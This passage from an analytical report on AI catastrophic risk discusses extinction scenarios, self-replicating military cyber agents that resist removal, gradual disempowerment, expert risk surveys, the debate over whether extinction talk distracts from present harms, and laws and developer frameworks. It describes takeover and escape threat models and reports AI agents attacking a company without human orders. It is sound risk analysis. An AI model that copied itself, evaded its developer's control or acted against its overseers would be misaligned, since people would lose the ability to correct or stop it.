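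The team concluded that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about but not impossible, and that none of its scenarios could happen by accident. An AI system would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without humans. It would need the last because causing extinction would take further action after society had collapsed.

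These requirements also make extinction an unlikely result of ordinary misuse. Criminals want money and armies want victory, so neither would have a reason to hunt down the last survivors. A group that did want everyone dead would have to keep working while its own members died. A misaligned AI system would at least not have that problem, so arguments that misuse could lead to extinction tend to rely on the argument about takeover.

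A pandemic caused by a biological weapon could kill millions of people while falling far short of extinction. In February 2025, Bales judged that existing chatbots probably did not substantially increase the risk of more groups acquiring such weapons, but expected that this could change. Models have improved a great deal since then, though laboratory skill is still needed. A germ could also escape by accident, as some have even from highly secure laboratories. In *Infinite Potential*, a report on a series of RAND exercises about government preparedness for advanced AI, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) propose capabilities including better biological surveillance and early warning. These would be useful whether a germ came from an AI-assisted attacker, a laboratory leak or nature.

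Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that the study should have started with an AI system gaining control over humanity. Such a system could order some people to kill others, as human rulers have done in many genocides. It would need no special weapon and could take as long as it needed. The criticism is fair, because the study concentrates on three physical threats. But the argument assumes that the AI system has already taken over and that people can never regain control. If both are true, the existential catastrophe has already happened, even if everyone is still alive.

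RAND's finding is good evidence that war or terrorism would not quickly lead to extinction. But the study excluded permanent dictatorship, gradual disempowerment and collapse without recovery, so it doesn't show that AI poses little existential risk.

### Cyber weapons that nobody can switch off

An army could also lose control of a weapon it had built on purpose. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) examine AI agents that would plan and carry out cyberattacks for a state without human direction. They expect states to aim such agents at electricity, water and fuel services, because threatening these is a way to coerce an enemy. A small country that can't afford nuclear weapons might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed its government.

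A rogue drone soon runs out of fuel or ammunition, but a software agent needs neither. It could copy itself, spread parts of itself across computers in many countries, and replace any part that defenders removed. Recovery would be harder than after an ordinary cyberattack, because after engineers restored a power station's computers, copies elsewhere could attack them again. Dubber and Lazar think that removing every copy might mean rebuilding parts of the world's telecommunications network.

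They answer three objections:

- **Such agents would be too fragile.** Computer networks follow clear rules and are easier for software to make sense of than a battlefield. WannaCry and NotPetya were tiny programs that could not adapt at all, and together they did more than $14 billion of damage.
- **Large models would be too conspicuous.** Thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes from well-resourced companies without anyone noticing in time.
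- **States could ban them.** Inspectors would struggle to verify a ban, because a state that reveals the software flaws it has found makes them useless.

When Dubber and Lazar wrote, there was no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They thought agents still lacked the ability to plan reliably over a whole operation. The attack on Hugging Face a year later showed that agents could break into another company without human orders, so this part of the argument has become more plausible. But OpenAI could still shut its agents down. An agent that spread itself across the world and survived a determined effort to remove it would be new, and the paper describes slow connections between distant computers as a real obstacle.

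The paper claims only that these agents could cause a catastrophe, which it defines as a rare event with enormous losses. Its example from the lower end of the scale is the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed roughly 230,000 people, far below Grey and Segerie's threshold of a tenth of humanity. Dubber and Lazar also recommend manual controls, paper copies of important records and separate networks for separate services. With these, people could keep the water running even if they never removed the last copy of the agent.

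### Why recovery might fail this time

Humanity has recovered from catastrophes before. Europe's population grew back after the Black Death, though it took well over a century. Germany and Japan had lived under years of intense propaganda and were in ruins in 1945, but both were prosperous democracies a generation later. Anyone who thinks humanity would not recover from AI-enabled harms has to explain why they would be different.

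The historical record is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks. Humans have existed for only a small part of the Earth's history, and *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that some past cataclysms might have wiped humans out if they happened now. Past recoveries also often relied on help from places that had escaped the worst, as when American money and food helped to rebuild Europe after 1945. After a global collapse, there might be no such place left to help.

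AI could make recovery harder by leaving people without the skills they need. When hackers cut power in Ukraine in 2015, engineers restored it by working the switches by hand, but a generation that had left such work to AI might not know how. Disinformation could make it harder to agree on what to rebuild first. Both problems would slow recovery and lead to more deaths, but survivors can relearn skills and rebuild trust, so neither is a good reason to expect a permanent collapse.

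Kulveit and colleagues argue that in the past, a society that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed, because even the worst regimes needed workers and soldiers. If AI could do all of that work, a government or economy could neglect people indefinitely and continue to function.

The argument depends on nearly complete automation. As long as people mine the metals and repair the power lines, they can refuse to work, and Richards and colleagues expect this to remain true for a long time. AI would also have to replace people in almost every country, since a country that still depended on its citizens could offer an alternative. Kulveit and colleagues explain why a fully automated society might never return power to people, but they don't show that such a society will come about.

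This route to permanence also conflicts with Kasirzadeh's. In the perfect storm, the grids fail and AI fails with them, because data centres need electricity. People would then regain some leverage, if only because someone would have to repair things by hand. In gradual disempowerment, people lose their leverage because the machines keep working. Adding up every harm on both lists would therefore exaggerate the risk. The two scenarios could still happen one after the other. Bales suggests that a weakened state might fall to a coup, after which the new rulers could use AI to build a much stronger state.

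Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring people's loss of influence while they can still reverse it. Governments could track the share of the economy that goes to AI systems, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how far courts and lawmakers rely on it. One warning sign would be a long fall in labour's share of the American economy, after a century at around 60 per cent.

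## How experts rank the threats, and whether one crowds out another

Governments and research funders don't have the money or staff to work equally hard on all of these threats, so they need some way to compare them. That is difficult when one threat already has victims and another has never happened. They can have experts rate every threat on the same scale, or multiply each threat's probability by the harm it would do. Some critics think priorities have already gone wrong, because talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is harming now.

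### A survey of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues report how 272 experts from 37 countries rated the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT repository. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

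For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as before, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and the number with relevant expertise ranged from 34 to 163 per risk.

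| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The starting figure for misalignment is approximate because it comes from adding the 8-point fall that Saeri and colleagues report to the 9 per cent that remained.

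The differences near the top are too small to show which threat is worst. The 95 per cent confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent, which includes the estimates for every other risk in the table except false information. The experts also had different priorities. Each could pick three of the 24 risks as their main concerns, and only 27 per cent picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Opinion on misalignment was especially divided. Some experts thought a disaster was unlikely but could happen very fast, while others found it implausible with current kinds of AI.

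### What the categories combine

AI takeover does not have its own category. Misalignment comes closest, but a misaligned system could do catastrophic damage long before it had power over anyone. The botnet that Amodei fears might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which would be enough to count as catastrophic.

Dangerous capabilities, the risk with the highest figure, covers AI systems whose skill at tasks such as deception, hacking or weapons design could cause mass harm, whether through criminal use, misalignment or accident. An expert who worries only about terrorists and one who worries only about takeover could therefore both give this category 21.5 per cent.

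The "weapons and cyberattacks" category covers only deliberate use by people, but it groups hacking with autonomous, biological and nuclear weapons. Some of the experts may have been thinking mainly about engineered germs, so the 21 per cent is not an estimate for cyberattacks alone. It isn't an estimate for military harm either, because the category ranges from national weapons programmes to individuals misusing ordinary AI tools.

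"False information" means errors that AI systems spread unintentionally. Deliberate disinformation and fraud have separate categories, and neither was among the five risks that experts rated most severe. The 12.8 per cent figure therefore does not measure the danger from deepfakes or swarms of fake accounts.

The definition of catastrophe combines very different harms too. An outcome qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage of another kind, such as a global loss of privacy. Extinction was in the same top level. Grey and Segerie's threshold, a tenth of humanity, is about 800 times higher than a million deaths. The financial threshold is lower still, because it equates each death with $100,000 in losses, while American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than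 2,000 people but would have qualified because of its cost. Saeri and colleagues recognise the problem, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to an event that kills more than 100 million people.

### Why forecasters give much lower numbers

Participants in forecasting tournaments have estimated the chance of catastrophe from AI by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. The experts' figure for dangerous capabilities is roughly 60 to 2,000 times as high. Saeri and colleagues attribute the difference to the tournaments' stricter threshold of about 800 million deaths. That must explain much of it, since many more events could kill a million people or cost $100 billion than could kill 800 million.

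The people answering also differed. The 272 experts specialise in AI risk and have no proven record as forecasters. Some nominated themselves, which people who already worry about AI are probably more likely to do. In the 2022 tournament, too, AI experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters. Both groups would have to answer the same question to show how much of the gap comes from the threshold and how much from the people.

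Saeri and colleagues also compared their results with forecasts from the platform Metaculus about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. They describe the two sets of estimates as broadly consistent, within a factor of ten. But 2 and 20 per cent are also within a factor of ten, and a government might respond very differently to the two.

It would also be a mistake to combine the experts' figures into a single probability. The researchers warn in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that the risks are not independent and that the categories overlap. For example, a single engineered pandemic could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Treating these as independent risks of exactly 10 per cent each would produce an unjustified 85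 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe.

The answers may already be out of date, because the last round ended in November 2025, before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Which risks the experts think people can reduce

The experts thought pragmatic efforts would cut the chance of catastrophe by a little under half for risks from dangerous capabilities, from weapons and cyberattacks, and from misalignment. They expected a cut of more than half for competitive dynamics, the pressure on companies and countries to race each other. These risks might be easier to reduce than others, or the estimates might only have had more room to fall because they started high. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described these efforts only briefly, so one expert may have imagined better safety tests while another imagined a treaty.

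Even with such efforts, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Better-behaved models would do little to reduce environmental harm, inequality or unemployment, or to change who owns the most powerful AI.

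The experts put most of the responsibility for reducing the risks on governments and the developers of general-purpose models, but thought users and the general public were most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues add that developers have little incentive to slow down on their own, because most of the benefit would go to other people.

### Multiplying probability by harm

Saeri and colleagues put a million deaths and extinction at the same level. Ranking by expected loss distinguishes them because it multiplies the number of deaths in each disaster by its probability.

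A hypothetical disaster with a 10 per cent chance of killing a million people in the next five years has an expected loss of 100,000 deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, but nobody knows how likely it is in that time.

| Assumed chance of extinction | Expected deaths from extinction | Expected deaths from the smaller disaster | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 100,000 | The smaller disaster |
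| 1 in 80,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | Neither |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 100,000 | Extinction |
| 1 in 100 | 80,000,000 | 100,000 | Extinction |

The ranking changes at an extinction probability of 1 in 80,000. People who put the chance at one in a million and people who put it at one in 10,000 would probably both call extinction "very unlikely", but they would reach opposite conclusions about which threat deserves more attention. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from being born, and counting 80 billion of those people would lower the threshold to about 1 in 880,000.

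Published estimates fall on both sides of the crossover, so they can support either ranking. If every catastrophe behind the experts' 21 per cent estimate for weapons and cyberattacks killed exactly a million people, the expected loss would be 210,000 deaths. For a disaster that killed 800 million people, the expected loss ranges from 80,000 deaths under the lowest tournament estimate to 2.8 million under the highest.

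The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals on the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. Engineers who spoke to the physicist Richard Feynman afterwards put the risk at about 1 in 100.

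Price uses commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could wipe out humanity. By that standard, those who want to dismiss the danger would have to be extremely sure they were right, so the burden of proof is on them.

Critics can object that a calculation based on guesses only looks precise. Price replies that people often have to make decisions about risk with rough and disputed numbers, and that doing nothing is also a decision. This is true, but some guesses are much better informed than others. The Challenger engineers, as Price acknowledges, had designed the seals they warned about, while nobody has experience with a superintelligent system.

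Price also considers Pascal's mugging, a problem related to the Pascal's wager objection, in which a threat is so large that it outweighs any doubt about whether it is real. Like Carlsmith, Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 would mean about 30 million expected deaths.

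Price makes a good case for investigating the risk of extinction, but a large expected loss doesn't show where money would do the most good. Suppose the chance of extinction in the example is 1 in 10,000, so its expected loss is eight times that of the smaller disaster. A programme that cut the chance of the smaller disaster from 10 to 9 per cent would save 10,000 lives on average. If the same money reduced the chance of extinction by only a hundredth of its value, it would save 8,000. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how well particular measures would work, so their results don't show where to spend the money either.

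### The case that extinction talk is a distraction

In September 2026, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for AI development to slow down because of existential risk. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) found the timing suspicious because public opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Lennard argued that talking about a future catastrophe is "a highly convenient way" for the executives to avoid dealing with harm that AI is already doing, an argument that works even if they are sincere.

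Some people who take extinction risk seriously partly agree. In Mills's *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton business school, said that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse". But he thought it was crowding out other subjects, such as how to encourage employers to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them.

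The strongest version of the crowding-out argument is that institutions have limited capacity. Legislators have time for only a few AI bills, regulators employ few specialists, and research funders have only so much money. Extinction is more dramatic than fraud or a biased hiring program, so it can take up much of this time, staff and money. A focus on extinction may also suit AI companies. Warning about its own technology can help a company attract investors, because the technology sounds powerful, and get invited to help write the rules, because the company sounds responsible. If those rules apply only to systems that don't exist yet, the company spends little to comply, and the rules don't help people AI has already harmed.

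### Do warnings make people care less about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most in the United States and some in Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated, among other things, how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

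The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they increased the belief that AI could cause such harms by 0.18 points. Whichever headlines they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

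One result suggested that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for the number of comparisons. In the third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, the difference was slightly in the other direction and could easily have been due to chance.

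This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But people in the experiments could rate both kinds of risk highly, while a legislator with limited time has to choose between them. The experiments also measured reactions to a single set of headlines, not to months of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes herself says only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

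### Laws, money and research

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, divide the institutional version of the distraction argument into four claims: that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. For each claim, they ask whether the effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention away from present harms.

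Swoboda and colleagues find little support for most of the argument that concern about AI takeover crowds out concern about other harms. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings about takeover. Executives already had influence over policy because their companies were rich and powerful. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one that focused on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are possible. Someone worried about bias might work on removing offensive material from training data, while someone worried about takeover might consider this ineffective.

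Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but the arguments don't depend on that. One of them has become weaker since Swoboda and colleagues wrote. They found limited evidence that companies consistently direct discussion towards future risks, but the heads of several companies did so publicly in September 2026.

When extinction was last in the news, in 2023, the US government and several foundations still acted on AI's present harms. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In August, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. That was more than twice its 2021 grant. President Biden's executive order on AI in October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In November, ten American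 foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

Google searches also show no general loss of interest in present harms. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" increased after the burst of publicity about extinction. In a simple statistical model of the search data, more interest in existential risk was associated with somewhat less interest in copyright but more in the Algorithmic Justice League. The model can't rule out other causes, such as news stories that affected several topics at once.

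The agenda of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the critics' argument better. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the other covered threats to democracy, rights and equality. The organisers said countries could deal with the other harms through their own laws and existing international talks. That may be a good reason, but ministers still spent most of the risk discussions on future dangers.

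These examples don't settle the question, because interest in every aspect of AI grew after ChatGPT appeared. Suppose a foundation's AI budget rises from $10 million to $30 million, and its spending on present harms rises from $8 million to $12 million. The share spent on present harms has fallen from 80 to 40 per cent. Supporters of the distraction argument would point to the smaller share, and opponents to the extra $4 million. Neither figure shows what the foundation would have spent on present harms if nobody had talked about extinction.

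*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists gave more prominence to concrete harms than researchers did. Misuse by malicious people ranked second among the risks in news articles and third in research papers, and misinformation was also more prominent in the news. Coverage in the period studied did not focus mainly on extinction, but extinction later became a leading news story in September 2026.

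Researchers who work on the two kinds of risk mostly ignore each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics conferences and half on AI safety. They had an AI model score how much each paper engaged with the other field, and classified 95.4 per cent as not engaging substantially. Researchers tried to discredit the other side in only 32 papers, so the public argument is much fiercer than the academic one. These figures cover only what researchers write about, so they don't show whether one field would have had more money without the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that both fields worry about transparency and weak oversight, so some research could serve both.

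According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple version of the distraction argument but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A better test would count the hours legislators spend on each kind of harm, the staff regulators assign to it and the grants researchers receive for it, before and after a surge in warnings like the one in September 2026. It would also need a comparison, perhaps with countries where the warnings got less coverage. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that extinction talk harms work on present problems remains plausible but unproven, as does the opposite claim that it helps by making people take AI more seriously in general.

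### Which warnings make people act

Many people agree, when asked, that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that used the wording of the May 2023 statement. In a poll of American voters two months after the statement, 70 per cent agreed, as did about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. But agreeing takes little effort, and it doesn't show that people would sign a petition or change their vote.

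Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tried to find out which warnings might lead to action. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. People saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling. This format forced them to choose between risks, unlike the rating scales in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

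Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. People aged 18 to 24 were slightly more receptive and ranked it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth can speed up, and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. The test didn't examine these explanations, and it measured which messages people preferred, not what they did afterwards.

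The results suggest that extinction competes poorly for the public's attention, which is evidence against one version of the distraction argument. They don't show the same for officials, who may listen more to scientists and executives than to voters. They also date from a year before the warnings of September 2026.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues, and they take the risk of extinction seriously. They recommend talking about jobs and children because they hope public pressure over these concerns will lead to rules that also reduce larger risks. This could work if the rules made developers more accountable for everything their models do. But a law that only kept chatbots away from children, or helped workers who had lost their jobs, would do almost nothing to stop an AI takeover.

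## Which laws and safeguards answer which threat

A safeguard works only if it can constrain whoever causes the harm. Banks can stop a payment to a fraudster, but they have no say in how OpenAI trains its models or how an army picks its targets. The table below compares the four threats on the five questions and lists the measure that seems best suited to each.

| | AI takeover | Fraud and disinformation | Cyberattacks by people | Military harm |
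|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts, and why? | An AI system, for an aim nobody chose | Criminals, campaigns and governments, for money or influence | Criminals, spies and activists, for money, secrets or a cause | States, to win a war |
| What does AI add? | The threat itself | Cheap, convincing messages in huge numbers | Speed, and skills the attackers lack | Many more targets per day |
| What limits the harm? | AI's need for human labour, hardware and permission | People's limited attention, and banks that stop payments | Differences between systems, backups and manual controls | Supply of weapons, enemy defences and commanders' restraint |
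| Are failures visible and correctable? | Small ones can be, but a complete takeover could not be undone | Fraud often, disinformation rarely | Usually in the end, though stolen data stays stolen | Deaths are visible, but their causes can stay secret |
| Who can prevent it? | Frontier developers, and governments that can restrain all of them | Banks, platforms, police and lawmakers | Software makers and everyone who installs their fixes | Governments and commanders |
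| Best-aimed measure | Outside checks on training, with the power to delay it | Payment delays for fraud, and action against coordinated fake accounts for disinformation | Faster repairs and better protection of passwords | Enough time and evidence to review each target |

### Safeguards that miss

If banks held every large payment to a new recipient for a day, some fraud victims would realise their mistake in time to cancel. The agents that attacked Hugging Face made no payments, so the delay would not have affected them. Labels on AI-generated videos have the same limit, because a system could copy itself to another company's servers without using a fake video. An AI system trying to take over might at some point try to move money or impersonate somebody, and these measures could then get in its way, though it could look for a way around them.

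Slowing frontier training would do little to reduce most scams, because criminals could still use the chatbots and voice-cloning tools they already have even if every frontier developer stopped training tomorrow. The AI-linked losses that Americans reported to the FBI for 2025 came from scams that used models that are now out of date. A slowdown might prevent new kinds of fraud that need better models, but the existing kinds are profitable without them.

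A company's safety rules don't bind a military. Early in 2026, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow any lawful military use of Claude. Anthropic refused to give up its bans on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites this designation as a worrying example of government control over AI companies. Anthropic could refuse to supply the military, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from buying another company's model or running an open one.

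### What the laws count as dangerous

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk" and follow it. The law defines such a risk partly by its size. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage to property. The model must also do one of three things:

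- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or do something unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Grey and Segerie's threshold for a catastrophe, a tenth of humanity, is about 16 million times the law's threshold of fifty deaths. A low threshold makes sense for a law that mainly requires plans and reports, since legislators want to hear about a danger long before it threatens a tenth of humanity.

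The three conditions on the model's conduct exclude much more than the threshold does. A person gave Claude its tasks in the attack on Mexican government agencies, so a similar attack would probably fall outside the definition even if it cost more than $1 billion. That is odd, because the law's list of concerns includes AI-enabled hacking. The case of the students in Changsha would be harder to classify, because their agents sometimes worked unattended.

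The law covers fraud only if an AI system commits it unsupervised and a single incident costs more than $1 billion. All the AI-linked losses reported to the FBI in 2025 add up to less than that. The law does not cover disinformation, and it excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Even without that exclusion, the strike on the school in Minab would not meet any of the three conditions, because a human reportedly approved the target, although the strike killed far more than 50 people.

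The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives major accidents and harm to democratic processes as examples.

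The code sets no minimum death toll or dollar loss. Its signatories commit to keeping systemic risks "acceptable" (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) and have to justify what they count as acceptable. The code covers more kinds of harm than California's law but gives companies more room to argue about what is serious.

The code defines harmful manipulation as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. A network of fake accounts could qualify, but a cloned voice used to defraud one pensioner probably wouldn't. The AI Act covers deepfakes separately, through disclosure rules.

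| Harm | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Evading control, above the threshold | Loss of control |
| Disinformation | Not covered | Harmful manipulation, if large-scale or aimed at important decision-makers |
| Fraud | Only if unsupervised and above the threshold | Not one of the four named risks, unless it amounts to harmful manipulation |
| Hacking that people supervise | Not covered | Offensive hacking |
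| Hacking that nobody supervises | Covered above the threshold | Offensive hacking, and possibly loss of control |
| Military targeting | Lawful federal activity excluded | Not one of the four named risks |

The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to companies that provide models with systemic risk, not to others who build AI systems with those models. The AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same model to the public and to an army, the Act still covers the model, but not the targeting system the army builds with it. Rules for that system have to come from the army's government, the law of war or the accord governments are discussing in Geneva.

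### What developers promise

Frontier developers also have their own safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But the law lets developers decide most of the content, so a developer can openly weaken its framework and still comply.

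In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities that its Preparedness Framework tracks, and said it would deal with the risk through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. In September, by contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could be misused to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations.

OpenAI's choice is defensible if the worry is elections, because a persuasive model's effect on an election depends heavily on how many voters it reaches, which a laboratory test can't measure. The choice is harder to defend if the worry is takeover, because an AI system might need to persuade only a few of the people who oversee it. By 2026, AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, so a test of this ability would be useful even if no campaign ever used AI to persuade voters.

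Of the three leading American developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have formal thresholds for hacking. Anthropic set none in its 2025 policy and committed only to keep studying the risk. It still withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, but if it had released the model, outsiders would have had no rule to hold it to.

The frameworks approach loss of control less directly. OpenAI tracks whether a model can speed up AI research, and lists models hiding their abilities and undermining safeguards as subjects for further study. Google DeepMind's September revision went further and addressed models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. These abilities are reasonable to test for, but whether a model would use them depends on its aims, which tests measure much less reliably.

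Competition can weaken companies' voluntary safety promises. OpenAI's 2025 revision allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to hold back more capable models until it had adequate safeguards, even if other companies didn't do the same. Nine months later, it delayed its next model anyway. Companies may do less or more than their voluntary frameworks require, so the frameworks don't predict their behavior very well.

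### Should developers release model weights?

Releasing model weights is the clearest case of a measure that could help with one threat and make another worse. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor, retrain or switch off the copies.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI, which they call nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control. Their main objection is that such limits won't work for long. Nuclear controls had a physical bottleneck, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, but the methods for building AI models are widely known and training costs keep falling. In their follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, a government would have to keep adding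 restrictions, perhaps on open models, then on paid access and eventually on published research.

They also think restricting AI models makes society more fragile. If many products depend on a few approved models, a flaw in one model affects every product built on it, much as worms in the 2000s spread easily because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. A country that relies on keeping models secret has few other defenses if somebody steals one.

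Narayanan and Kapoor would focus instead on improving resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could pay for AI-assisted security testing to protect schools, hospitals and power companies from hackers. They could guard against biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used a chatbot. AI-assisted security testing has a precedent in fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual input to make it fail. Fuzzers are free to download and have long found flaws on a scale no human can match, but defenders became their main users.

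The case for resilience over restricting models is strong where the threat is fraud or hacking. Criminals already have capable models, so restricting the next one takes little away from them, and defenders benefit from open models too. When commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the July attack, the company used an open Chinese model. But resilience requires many slow institutions to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American federal government is not known for its competence at this kind of work. A delay of a few months can also be valuable if software makers use it to repair flaws, as Project Glasswing tried to do. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders more time.

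Restriction looks much better to someone whose main fear is takeover. After the July attack, OpenAI locked away the research model that had led it. If the company had already published the weights, nobody could have locked away every copy, and retraining would have fixed only OpenAI's copy. Resilience also assumes that society can still respond after the harm, and after a takeover it may not be able to.

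Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this, writing that encouraging open models will help if AI is a normal technology but would "risk unleashing out-of-control superintelligence" if it isn't. They recommend cautiously promoting open releases for now, while preparing to change course. But changing course would affect only later models, because a government can't recall weights people have already downloaded.

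They accept this risk because they consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that its true probability may be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and astronomers kept observing it to settle which. Research might similarly show whether AI systems could ever become dangerous in this way. That is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't justify taking an irreversible step before the results are in.

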